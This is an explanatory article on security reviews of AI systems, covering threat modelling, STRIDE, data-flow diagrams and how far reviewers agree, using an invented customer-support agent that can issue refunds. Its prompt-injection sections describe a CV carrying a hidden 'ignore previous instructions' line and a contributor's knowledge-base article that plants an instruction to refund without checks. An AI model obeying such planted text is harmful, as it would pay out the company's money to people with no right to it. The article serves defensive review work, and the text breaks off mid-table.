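# Architecture decision records, data-flow diagrams and release gates in the security review of AI systems

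## What a security review of an AI system examines

In a security review, reviewers examine a system's design and the evidence about its security, then decide whether it is secure enough to build, change or release. The reviewers may be the engineers building the system, a separate security team in the same company, or outside contractors. They read descriptions of the system, question its designers, check test results, and record what an attacker could do and what would prevent it. They seldom give a simple yes or no, and may instead make a release conditional on fixing specific flaws, send a design back, or refer a remaining risk to a manager with the authority to accept it.

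Much of a security review is judgement, and competent reviewers of the same system can reach different findings. Teams that want the outcome to depend less on the reviewer write things down, mainly in four documents. A data-flow diagram shows the parts of the system and the data that moves between them. A trust-tier table lists what the team trusts, and how far. Architecture decision records explain why the team built the system the way it did, with one short dated text for each decision. A release gate sets the conditions the system must meet before it is released to users.

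### What reviewers do, and when

The core of a review is threat modelling, which means working out from a description of a system what could go wrong, how badly, and what to do about it. *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, Microsoft's current guidance for developers, starts with what the system is for, who uses it and what in it is worth protecting. These assets include obvious ones, such as money and passwords, and ones that are easy to overlook, such as customers' trust. The group then draws a diagram of the system and uses it to look for ways the system could be abused. Microsoft recommends at least two hours for the meeting and expects the group to spend most of the first hour reaching a common understanding of the architecture and its uses.

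For each threat, the group records who the attacker is, what conditions the attack requires, what the attacker does, and how the attack affects the assets and users. The threat then goes into the tracker the engineers use for their other work, along with tasks for fixing it and testing the fix.

*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) spreads security work over the whole life of a product. While a team is still settling requirements, a central security group assigns it an adviser. During design, the team builds the threat model and sets any release criteria specific to the product. Developers use this model to identify the code that blocks high-priority threats and take most care over it, and testers check that the code does block them. Before release, a team independent of the developers reviews the whole product. Microsoft starts this early because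 it considers security much cheaper and less risky to add during design than afterwards, though its guidance gives no figures to support this.

Microsoft (2026) reports that model updates, new tools and changes in agent behaviour outpace traditional review processes. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* divides an AI system's life into design, development, deployment and operation, and 11 of the 15 families of safeguards in its table appear at all four stages. A design-stage verdict therefore goes out of date quickly, and somebody has to be able to repeat the review.

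### Origins at Microsoft

Microsoft has had a written method of threat modelling since 1999. The internal paper *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) recommended that every product team identify threats from the design while still working on it, using a list of six threat types called STRIDE. It also distinguished three terms that are often confused. A threat is anything that could happen, maliciously or not, with an undesirable effect on the system's resources. A vulnerability is a characteristic of the system that makes a threat possible, and an attack is a malicious intruder's action to exploit a vulnerability.

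Pressure to make such work compulsory came in the early 2000s, when malicious software exploited home computers newly connected to the internet. Microsoft launched its Trustworthy Computing initiative in January 2002, according to its short history of the period. Early that year, it told more than 11,000 Windows engineers to stop development for ten weeks of security work, according to Microsoft's news service. These emergency measures led to a standing process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner dates its launch to July 2004, the year Microsoft first made its use mandatory. The mandate covered software that handled personal or sensitive information, was used by organisations, or connected to a network. Games for very young children were exempt.

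The early results were encouraging but limited. In the two years after Microsoft released Windows Server 2003, it issued one security bulletin for the system's web server, concerning a component that is not installed by default. Lipner and Howard thought it premature to make conclusive claims. They compared each product with its earlier version, which cannot separate the effect of the SDL from that of other changes between versions. They also reported that the central security team ranked threat modelling as the most important part of the process, and acknowledged that this ranking was based on the team's opinions rather than measurement.

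*Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) explains why Microsoft's threat modeling method had changed since 1999. Many early sessions were brainstorming. Shostack wrote that this may work for experts, but that even they have problems with completeness and repeatability, meaning how closely a second review's findings would match the first's. Microsoft moved to a more prescriptive procedure with four steps: draw the system, enumerate the threats, choose mitigations and validate the result. Shostack also found that the advice to "think like an attacker" was meaningless to many engineers.

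In its current guidance, Microsoft calls thinking like an attacker the most important and difficult part of threat modelling, and warns that STRIDE may miss design flaws that only this kind of thinking will catch. This makes it harder to run repeatable reviews, because the skill is hard to write down as a procedure that the next reviewer can follow.

### The parts of an AI application

The model is only one part of an AI application. It is usually a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text. Everything the model receives for one answer is its prompt. This includes the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, such as what the application is for, what tone to take and what never to do. The prompt can also include retrieved documents, which a search finds because they are relevant to the request, and memory, which is text the application keeps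 from earlier sessions. Tools are functions outside the model, such as a database query or a payment, that the model can request.

*Building effective agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes a model with retrieval, tools and memory as the basic building block of such systems. It uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own steps and tool use, rather than following a path programmers fixed in advance.

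A model cannot move money or open a file by itself; it can only request that a tool do so. It produces text that names a tool and the values to pass to it, and ordinary code reads that text and either carries out the call or refuses. The same kind of code assembles the prompt. Much of a security review examines this code that connects the model to the rest of the system, which is easy to overlook. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats prompt assembly as a security boundary in its own right. It reports that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries.

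Reviewers of an AI system need to know how prompts, memory and context are combined, which outside sources feed into them, and what trust assumptions apply. They also need to know which tools the model can call, whether it acts on its own initiative, and, where a human has to approve an action, what enforces the approval. Microsoft warns that threat modelling only works on the system as it actually operates, and that design documents may describe a simplified version. This warning applies to any review based on documents.

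Randomness makes the review harder because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Reviewers therefore have to consider a range of behaviour, including failures too rare to show up in a demonstration. Microsoft points out that a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global service. The usual practice of multiplying impact by likelihood then understates the risk of severe but improbable failures. Microsoft advises setting priorities by impact alone and using likelihood to choose the response. Rare and severe failures may go to a human, while frequent ones need automated controls.

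Opinions differ on how much of this is new. Microsoft writes that AI systems "collapse" the clear trust boundaries of conventional software, where data passes between parts trusted to different degrees. In joint guidance on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to handle AI security within their established cyber security frameworks, because they consider AI systems to be fundamentally IT systems. Both descriptions fit most applications, because the customer database and the payment system keep their existing trust boundaries but there are no such boundaries within the prompt.

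### Prompt injection

The missing boundary makes prompt injection possible, an attack in which a model follows instructions in text that the developer meant it to read as data. The term dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiters' system that tells a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements and then adds each candidate's CV to the prompt. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model does so. Security specialists call this form indirect prompt injection because the attacker doesn't need direct access to the system and can simply write a document that the system will later process.

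David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece because colleagues kept confusing the problem with an older one, SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a field on a web page, and careless code passes them to the database, which runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never interprets the text as a command. An LLM can't be protected this way, because it receives a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as data.

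Developers can lower the odds of a successful prompt injection attack by training the model to give priority to instructions, marking untrusted passages, or running a detector over incoming text. David C thinks there is a good chance that none of these will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection, and recommends focusing on ordinary code that limits what the model's output can cause. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be unsuitable for it.

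It is less clear how often attackers succeed in practice. OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten most critical risks to LLM applications. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first in the latest edition, for the third time running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). By the number of recorded incidents alone, it would not have made the list. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend heavily against injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the threat.

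### The running example: a support agent

The example from here on is an invented customer-support agent that reads customers' emails, retrieves knowledge-base articles, keeps notes on customers and can issue refunds. Its design is ordinary. Anthropic names customer support as one of two particularly promising uses of agents, and mentions both knowledge-base articles and refunds. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component in a similar support agent, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

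The invented agent has eight parts. Three are external entities outside the company's control: the customer, the article author and the payment service. The company controls the other five, which are three processes (the prompt builder, the model and the tool runner) and two data stores (the knowledge base and the customer notes). Some article authors are outside contributors, so the knowledge base contains text from people the company does not employ.

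When an email arrives, the prompt builder sends the model the system prompt, the email, the articles that match it and the notes on that customer. The model writes a reply and sometimes a request for a tool. The tool runner carries out the request by adding a line to the customer notes or instructing the payment service to send money.

Suppose an outside contributor edits an article about late deliveries and adds an instruction for the assistant to give a full refund, without further checks, to anyone who mentions a late parcel. In Kohnfelder and Garg's terms, the threat is that money goes to people with no right to it. The vulnerability is that an outsider's text can lead the model to request a refund and nothing afterwards stops the payment, and the attack is the edit. A filter on incoming email would find nothing, because the customers who profit need not write anything suspicious.

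David C repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Outside contributors may not issue refunds, so a model that has just read a contributor's article may not either. Taken strictly, the rule would stop this agent from refunding anybody, because every email it reads comes from a customer and customers may not issue refunds to themselves. The company has to give up the feature, require human approval for refunds, or allow a limited exception. The six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Two reviewers who followed that advice could reasonably disagree about whether to let the agent issue a refund of twenty pounds.

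## How much security reviewers disagree, and how to measure it

Two reviewers can disagree about the twenty-pound refund, and a single reviewer can be inconsistent, allowing it in March and forbidding it in December although the design hasn't changed. Neither fact shows which verdict is correct, so a company that wants to know how good its reviews are has to check agreement between reviewers, self-consistency and correctness separately.

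A review can be repeatable and still be wrong. Suppose the company's checklist covers customers' emails and the payment service but leaves out the knowledge base. Every reviewer who follows it passes the support agent, and would pass it again a year later, even though the contributor's edited article still triggers refunds. Conversely, two reviewers can each report only real flaws and still produce lists with little in common, because each missed much of what the other found.

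### Measures of agreement

The choice of measure depends on what the reviewers produce. For two lists of threats, A and B, the overlap is the number of threats they share divided by the number of distinct threats on either list:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Someone first has to decide which entries describe the same threat, and that is a judgement too. If one reviewer writes that a contributor can plant instructions in an article, and another writes that the model can request a refund nobody approved, these could count as one threat or two.

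Kendall's W measures agreement when several reviewers rank the same items. With *m* reviewers and *n* items, add up the ranks that each item received. S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average, and

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Suppose two reviewers rank three threats 1, 2 and 3, and a third reviewer ranks them 1, 3 and 2. The threats' rank totals are 3, 7 and 8, with an average of 6. The squared differences from that average add up to S = 9 + 1 + 4 = 14, so W is 168/216, or about 0.78. Identical rankings give a W of 1. Random rankings give about 1/*m* on average, not 0, so a low W from a small group can mean almost no agreement. The average correlation between pairs of reviewers, (*m*W − 1)/(*m* − 1), removes this effect.

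Verdicts need a different correction, because two reviewers who pass most releases will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this. Take two invented reviewers who each judge the same 50 releases:

| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer passes | 30 | 6 |
| First reviewer fails | 6 | 8 |

They agree on 38 of the 50 releases, or 76%. Each of them passes 36 releases, or 72%. Two people who passed 72% of releases at random would both pass a given release with probability 0.72 × 0.72 and both fail it with probability 0.28 × 0.28, which adds up to about 0.60. Kappa compares the observed agreement, *p<sub>o</sub>*, with this chance agreement, *p<sub>e</sub>*:

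$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.76 - 0.597}{1 - 0.597} \approx 0.40$$

The reviewers therefore achieved about 40% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. The table also shows that the pair made at least 12 wrong decisions out of 100, because at least one of them was wrong about each of the 12 releases they disagreed on.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If the two reviewers both passed 46 releases and each alone passed two of the other four, they would agree 92% of the time, yet kappa would be slightly below zero. Reporting the raw agreement and the table of counts alongside kappa is safer.

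### Rankings and lists of threats

*Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (Miller, Appleby and colleagues, 2013) reports the largest direct test of security experts' rankings, which predates modern AI systems. The researchers worked with CESG, then the British government's technical authority on information security. A senior member of CESG's staff designed a fairly typical government system, and CESG's experts identified ten ways to attack it, such as emailing a user a PDF that takes over the user's computer. Thirty-nine security professionals, in seven groups, heard a presentation about the system and asked questions. Each then ranked the attacks, without conferring, by how hard they would be to carry out undetected.

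One attack received every rank from 1 to 10. Most of the experts thought it fairly easy, but asking only one of them could have produced any answer. The other nine attacks each received at least eight of the ten ranks. Some of this spread may come from the description, which did not name the exact hardware and software, so the experts had to assume what was typical for such a system.

Agreement within the seven groups ranged from a W of 0.33 to 0.88. The lowest value came from a group of five and implies an average correlation between pairs of members of only about 0.16. The highest came from a group of four and implies about 0.84. Miller and colleagues warn against concluding that the most consistent group was better. Its members may have shared an office, while members of the other groups may never have met, and the researchers could not release the details needed to check this.

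Averaged rankings agreed much more closely than individual ones. When Miller and colleagues averaged the ranks within each group, the seven resulting rankings agreed well with one another and with the ranking of all 39 experts. Some agreement with the overall ranking was guaranteed, because it included each group's members. Nobody knew the true order of difficulty, so the study shows that averaging makes rankings more repeatable but cannot show that it makes them more correct.

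Finding attacks is harder than ranking ten that somebody else has identified. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) gave two teams of industry experts the same documents about a mobile app that updates vehicle software. Each team had up to six hours over two days to draw the system and list the threats to it. The researchers then assessed the lists, and industry experts checked the assessment.

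One team found 12 threats and the other found 13, with 6 in common. The assessors judged all of them correct. Together the teams found 12 + 13 − 6 = 19 distinct threats, so the overlap is 6/19, or about 0.32. A company that hired only one of the teams would have missed six or seven of the 19 known threats.

The teams agreed more on high-priority threats. One team found four, and the other found the same four and four more, an overlap of 0.5. Among the medium- and low-priority threats, the overlap was 2/11, or about 0.18. The first team also listed 15 threats with too little detail for the assessors to judge. The other team had discussed eight of these and dismissed them as infeasible, so the lists differed partly because the teams had different views of which threats were worth writing down.

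These figures come from a single pair of teams, which used different variants of STRIDE. One team had four members, including a trainee, and the other had three. The overlap of 0.32 therefore mixes the effects of changing the people and changing the method.

### Severity scores, and the same people nine months later

Once reviewers have found a flaw, they have to decide how serious it is. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A person answers eight set questions about the vulnerability, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which falls into a severity band from none to critical. Because the questions and the formula are fixed, CVSS is a good test of how far a written procedure can standardise judgement.

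*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 196 people who score vulnerabilities with CVSS. Each participant scored four vulnerabilities, mostly of common types. The researchers focused on three CVSS questions that experienced users had called troublesome. One of them, Scope, asks whether a flaw in one component affects resources beyond it. Participants split roughly 60 to 40 on Scope for every vulnerability the researchers examined. At that rate, two randomly chosen participants would agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% if they answered by coin toss.

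Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same vulnerabilities again, mixed with two that were new to them. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) landed in a different severity band, and 68% of the participants changed at least one. Of the changed ratings, 27 were higher and 24 lower, so the participants had not simply become stricter. When individual reviewers' scores vary this much, two reviewers are likely to disagree as well.

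The figure probably overstates the problem in everyday work. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases for the second round, and participants scored alone, whereas an assessment at work involves about ten people on average.

The CVSS documentation includes worked examples and rules for specific cases, so the researchers could also check whether the answers were right. For example, they asked what the Availability part of the score covers, which the documentation limits to the performance and operation of the affected component. Only 74 of the 196 participants chose that answer, while 112 chose a wrong one that also included the availability of data. A company that measured only agreement would have missed this error and treated those 112 matching answers as a success.

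Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who said they consulted the official documents while scoring scored more accurately, but about 30% of participants had never read them. The documents may not be the cause, since careful people may be more likely to open them. All the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation.

### Agreement studies on AI systems

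Studies of agreement on the security of AI systems are recent and cover only parts of a review. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) had two assessors score 15 security controls, such as access control and vulnerability scanning, in each of two open-source AI projects. The assessors used fixed copies of the projects' files and a written scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%), for a kappa of 0.41. All but one of the disagreements were by a single point, and a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.73.

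Most of the disagreements concerned controls that a project described in prose without a file the assessors could inspect. For example, documentation may describe vulnerability scanning although nothing in the project enforces it. The largest gap was over scanning in KServe, software for running models, which one assessor scored 0 and the other scored 2. Huang and colleagues' framework computes risk levels from the scores by fixed rules, but people still supply the scores. The study is small, with two assessors and 30 scores, but it suggests that reviewers are more likely to agree about a safeguard when the review document links to it than when the document only describes it.

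Reviewers agreed much more closely about threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets AI agents make purchases for people. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) had eight independent raters assess 25 threats. All eight rated five of the threats, and four rated each of the other 20. The raters answered the CVSS questions and ten more about agents, such as how much autonomy an attack exploits. The researchers calculated severity bands from these answers, and pairs of raters got the same band 92% of the time.

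That is far better than the CVSS survey would suggest, and the set-up explains some of the difference. The raters practised on two examples first, and the questionnaire told them which threat to consider and in which version of the system. The bands are also wide, so two raters can answer several questions differently and still place a threat in the same band. Aviv and colleagues obtained 0.98 with a statistic less sensitive than kappa to lopsided data. A second coefficient gave 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. These results indicate that trained raters can agree on the severity of a threat that somebody has already described to them.

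No published study appears to have compared how separate reviewers list the threats to the same AI system or decide whether to release it, the two steps on which a security review most depends. The nearest evidence comes from reviews of research papers. In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), reviewers checked studies of language models and security for nine common mistakes, and their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.27 to 0.77 depending on the mistake. A single overall figure would have hidden which mistakes needed a better definition.

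There is also little evidence on whether AI security experts are right when they agree. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared the practitioners' ranking behind OWASP's list with a ranking derived from 6,639 recorded incidents. Kappa between the two rankings was about 0.20, with a margin of error that included zero. However, the incident ranking can't be assumed correct, because language models sorted the incidents into categories, and the share they sorted correctly ranged from 93% in the best categories to 13% in the worst.

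### The blind double review

An organisation can measure how much its own reviewers disagree without waiting for better studies. It gives the same documents to two reviewers and compares what they write. Both should work from the same frozen version of the design, with the same time limit and the same form, which asks for each threat, the part of the system it concerns, its severity and a final verdict. They should not confer, or see each other's work or any earlier review, until both have finished. Meetings are a poor substitute for these separate reviews. *The Role of Diversity in Cybersecurity Risk Analysis* (Tuma and Van Der Lee, 2022) cites evidence of groupthink in safety analysis sessions, where participants do not all contribute what they know.

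A third person then matches the two lists, preferably without knowing who wrote which, and calculates the overlap. The lists also give a rough estimate of how many threats both reviewers missed. If the reviewers find threats independently of each other, the total number of threats is about the product of the two list lengths divided by the number of threats on both lists. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. For the two vehicle-software teams, this gives 12 × 13 / 6 = 26 threats, seven more than they found between them. The estimate tends to be too low if some threats are harder than others for everyone to spot.

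Comparing verdicts takes longer to yield anything useful. Even with 50 doubled reviews, the 95% confidence interval around the invented kappa of 0.40 runs from about 0.1 to 0.7. A small company will learn more from reading its reviewers' disagreements. If one reviewer of the support agent assumed that a human approves every refund because the documents did not say, the company should correct the documents. If both reviewers understood the design but disagreed about how much money the company can afford to lose, the company needs a written limit, and more detail in the diagram will not help.

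Comparing rankings alone can miss differences in strictness. A strict reviewer and a lenient one may put ten threats in the same order and still disagree about which of them should block a release. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities in language models, reports that an automated judge ranked two sets of responses roughly as three human experts did, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, but gave scores 23.8 and 18.4 points higher than theirs. With a fixed pass mark, the judge and the experts could have reached opposite verdicts.

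The organisation can also check a reviewer's self-consistency by sending them an old case months later, mixed in with new ones, as Wunder and colleagues did. It can check correctness by planting known flaws in a design and counting how many the reviewers find. Planted flaws only test for the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant, but without them or some other answer key, two reviewers who miss the same flaws will score well because they agree.

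Double reviews cost twice the reviewers' time, so most organisations could afford them only for a sample of releases.

### Whether disagreement is worth keeping

Some security specialists would object to treating disagreement as a defect, because the reviewer who disagrees with everyone else may have seen something new. In a study by Miller and colleagues, the rankings of five of the 39 experts correlated weakly or even negatively with the average. The researchers declined to call these experts wrong, writing that they might need training or might be ahead of the field and able to challenge its groupthink. Pressure to agree could silence such people. Agreement is also easy to produce by choosing people who think alike or models that give similar answers. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts simulated by a language model varied less than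 human ones, possibly because the simulated experts were less diverse.

People usually reply that an organisation can combine several independent reviews to get a steadier result while keeping the benefit of variety. This works well for lists of threats. Pooling the two vehicle-software teams' lists gives 19 correct threats, compared with at most 13 from either team alone, and keeps those that only one team noticed. It also leaves more entries to check, including vague ones like the 15 that the assessors could not judge.

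Averaging works less well, because it keeps an outlier's number but loses the reason for it. It also relies on reviewers' scores scattering around a common answer, which they don't always do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI responses about mental health, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. On some questions, when one expert scored high the others tended to score low, because they disagreed about what an AI system should do. The average of their scores may match nobody's view. If two security reviewers disagree in principle about letting an agent issue refunds, averaging their scores has the same problem, so the company has to choose a policy.

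A release verdict cannot be averaged. When their assessors disagreed, Huang and colleagues took the lower score in ambiguous cases. Under that rule, any one reviewer could block a release, which is safe but gives the strictest reviewer control of the schedule. A majority vote can be too lenient. If one reviewer in five notices that an outside contributor can edit the article on late deliveries, the other four will outvote that reviewer and the agent will be released with the flaw. A pooled list of findings would at least show the problem, and the reviewer's reasoning, to the person who signs off the release.

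## Data-flow diagrams and the threats read off them

Reviewers can compare or pool their findings only if they have the same system in mind. Two people with different ideas of how the support agent works will list threats to different parts of it, and some of their disagreements will be about the design rather than the threats. A data-flow diagram (DFD) gives them a common description. A reviewer can check each part of the diagram against a standard table of threat types to get a list of questions about what could go wrong.

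### The notation

Engineers were drawing DFDs to plan ordinary software by the end of the 1970s. Those diagrams had four kinds of element, and threat modellers later added a fifth, the trust boundary. In *Threat Modeling* (2006), Hernan, Lambert and colleagues give the symbols that Microsoft used:

| Element | Symbol | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| External entity | Rectangle | A person, organisation or outside system that the team does not control |
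| Process | Circle | A running program |
| Data store | Two parallel lines | A file, database or other place where data stays |
| Data flow | One-way arrow | Data moving from one element to another |
| Trust boundary | Dotted line | The border between parts that the team trusts to different degrees |

Hernan and colleagues call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective of the five diagram elements, because people trust the same party for one purpose and not for another. The company trusts a customer to describe a complaint but not to decide the refund. They also advise against drawing both sides of a boundary in the same detail. An attacker on the far side does not have to use the company's software or follow its protocols, so the team draws everything on that side as external entities, regardless of its internal structure.

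### Drawing the support agent

The team begins by setting the scope, which for the support agent means reviewing the five parts the company controls and treating the other three as external entities. It also writes down its assumptions, because reviewers will need them to decide which threats apply. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) describes a useful order for drawing the diagram. The team first draws the whole system as one process surrounded by the external entities that interact with it, then redraws that process as its main parts. More complex systems may need a third, more detailed drawing.

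With the eight elements in place, the team names and numbers each flow:

| Flow | From | To | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer | Prompt builder | Email |
| 2 | Article author | Knowledge base | New or edited article |
| 3 | Knowledge base | Prompt builder | Articles that match the email |
| 4 | Customer notes | Prompt builder | Notes on the customer |
| 5 | Prompt builder | Model | Complete prompt |
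| 6 | Model | Tool runner | Request for a tool |
| 7 | Tool runner | Customer notes | New line in the notes |
| 8 | Tool runner | Payment service | Refund instruction |
| 9 | Payment service | Tool runner | Confirmation or refusal |
| 10 | Tool runner | Prompt builder | Result of the tool call |
| 11 | Model | Customer | Reply |

The numbers let a reviewer attach a finding to flow 6 without describing where it is, and they make two reviewers' lists much easier to match. The team then draws a dotted line around the company's five parts. Flows 1, 2, 8, 9 and 11 cross it.

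The last step is to check that nothing is missing from the diagram. One of the rules of thumb from Hernan and colleagues is that every data store needs a writer and a reader. The first drawing of their own example, a system that collects sales figures, breaks this rule because it includes a database that nobody reads. The team has to draw the readers even if a designer considers them out of scope, because they matter to the security of the data.

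Another rule is that data cannot get from a person to a disk without a program in between. Flow 2 breaks this rule because it omits the publishing software that authors must use to edit the knowledge base. If another team runs that software, the reviewers can leave it out as long as they record their assumptions about it, such as that only registered authors can make changes.

Reviewers can use these rules to find gaps in the diagram, but only the people who built the system know whether the diagram matches it. To check, reviewers can ask an engineer to follow one email and one refund through the diagram, naming every file, service and setting the software uses on the way.

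### From elements to questions

Microsoft's six threat types, which make up the acronym STRIDE, all have plausible examples in the support agent:

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A stranger writes in under a customer's name |
| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | An attacker alters the amount in a refund instruction |
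| Repudiation | Plausibly denying an action | A customer denies asking for a refund, and the company has no record of the request |
| Information disclosure | Getting data one has no right to see | A reply contains another customer's notes |
| Denial of service | Making something unavailable to its users | A flood of emails keeps the agent from answering customers |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | An article author gets the model to issue a refund |

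The types overlap. In the sales example, an attacker who deletes a salesperson from the list of users both tampers with the list and denies that person the service. Hernan and colleagues count this as tampering and advise readers not to worry much about the label. Two reviewers may file the same threat under different types, so anyone matching their lists should go by what the attacker does.

The commonest way to use STRIDE is per element. Each kind of element is open to only some of the six types. A data store, for example, takes no actions that anyone could later deny, so reviewers skip repudiation for it. Applied to the support agent, the standard table gives this count:

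| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E | Number in the diagram | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | 3 | 6 |
| Process | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 3 | 18 |
| Data store | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | 2 | 6 |
| Data flow | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | 11 | 33 |
| Total | | | | | | | 19 | 63 |

Each tick becomes a question about one element, such as whether somebody could read flow 4 without permission or impersonate the payment service. Reviewers use the trust boundary to help decide where to spend their time, but it adds no questions.

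This fixed list makes the method repeatable. Two reviewers working separately will get the same 63 questions from the same diagram, as will one reviewer who returns to it a year later. Microsoft's *threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) describes the list of potential threats as automatic once the team knows the elements. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* adds that the diagram must be accurate and the design unchanged. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), the table that links elements to threat types makes the method systematic. It also suits Shostack's intended users, who were not security experts and could not be expected to think of all six types unprompted.

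The answers still need judgement. Reviewers may disagree, for example, about the outside contributor who hides a refund instruction in the article about late deliveries. One may see no threat of tampering with the knowledge base because only registered authors can edit articles, while another points out that a registered author could misuse that access. Both will probably dismiss tampering with flow 3, since the article reaches the prompt builder unchanged. That leaves elevation of privilege at the model, where a reviewer who knows about prompt injection will find the attack, but one who doesn't may write that the model has no privileges to steal.

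Reviewers also have to decide how much effort to spend on each flow. Hernan and colleagues would examine every flow but spend more effort on the exposed ones. They imagine a theorist who ignores flows that stay inside a trust boundary and a practitioner who replies that anything can fail. Dividing effort by exposure would give flow 3 in the support agent a low priority, even though it carries text written by outsiders.

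### Looking at pairs of elements

The alternative is STRIDE per interaction. Tuma and Scandariato's *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018) explains that a reviewer using this method considers what could go wrong between two components that exchange data, instead of considering each component in isolation as in STRIDE per element. For flow 6, those components are the model and the tool runner. The reviewer asks whether something other than the model could send the request, whether anyone could change it on the way, and whether the tool runner would carry out a refund it should refuse.

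Applying STRIDE to each interaction between components takes a larger table of threat types. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, quote a threat-modelling textbook that calls the method "too complex to use without a reference chart handy". The method's appeal is that many threats come from the way components fit together. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* cites an analysis of power-grid measuring equipment in which STRIDE worked well for single components but could miss threats that arise only between them. Hernan and colleagues had conceded that nobody could yet show that components which are safe alone stay safe together.

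Pairs may not be enough either. The refund attack runs through flows 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, and neither variant makes the reviewer consider all five at once. A reviewer can address this by tracing each piece of outside data from where it enters the system to the last thing it can affect.

### How many threats people find

Scandariato and colleagues measured how well newcomers do with STRIDE per element. Over three years, 57 master's students worked in teams on an online newspaper publishing system, using about 50 pages of documentation. They started in a four-hour lab session and had about ten days to finish. For each threat type and element they used a catalogue of more specific threats, and the researchers marked their reports with two measures:

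$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct threats}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect threats}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct threats}}{\text{correct} + \text{missed threats}}$$

In the first two years, about four in five of the threats the ten teams listed were correct (average precision 0.81), but the teams missed nearly two-thirds of those they should have found (average recall 0.36). In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with access controls and did slightly worse, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31. The work was also slow, with the earlier teams finding 1.8 correct threats an hour, not counting the time they spent writing them up.

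Recall here is measured against the catalogue. The researchers counted a threat as correct only if it matched a catalogue entry, so a team that spotted a real threat outside the catalogue would have lost marks. The teams could have missed a higher share of all real threats than this recall figure suggests.

The differences between teams matter most for judging repeatability. Three teams chose to analyse the part of the system that newspaper readers and advertisers use. They had the same training, documents and catalogue, and they found 15, 38 and 53 correct threats. The team that found 53 drew the smallest diagram, with seven elements. It also had five members, while the other two had three and four. But another five-member team, working on a different part of the system, found only 16. Teams that spent more hours did not reliably find more threats either.

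Many of the threats the teams missed were denial-of-service threats, for which the catalogue had 20 detailed entries. The researchers had the impression that the number of possible threats had overwhelmed the students, who still rated the method as fairly easy and did not seem to realise how much they had missed. A company can guard against missed threats by requiring a written answer to every question, with a reason whenever the answer is that there is no threat. A second reviewer can then see whether the first reviewer considered and dismissed a question or skipped it.

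Choosing between the two variants seems to matter less. Tuma and Scandariato compared them in an experiment with 110 students, and Mbaka and Tuma repeated it with 45 others, most of them in pairs, who analysed a home monitoring system. The teams' average results were:

| | Precision, per element | Precision, per interaction | Correct threats an hour, per element | Correct threats an hour, per interaction |
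|---|---|---|---|---|
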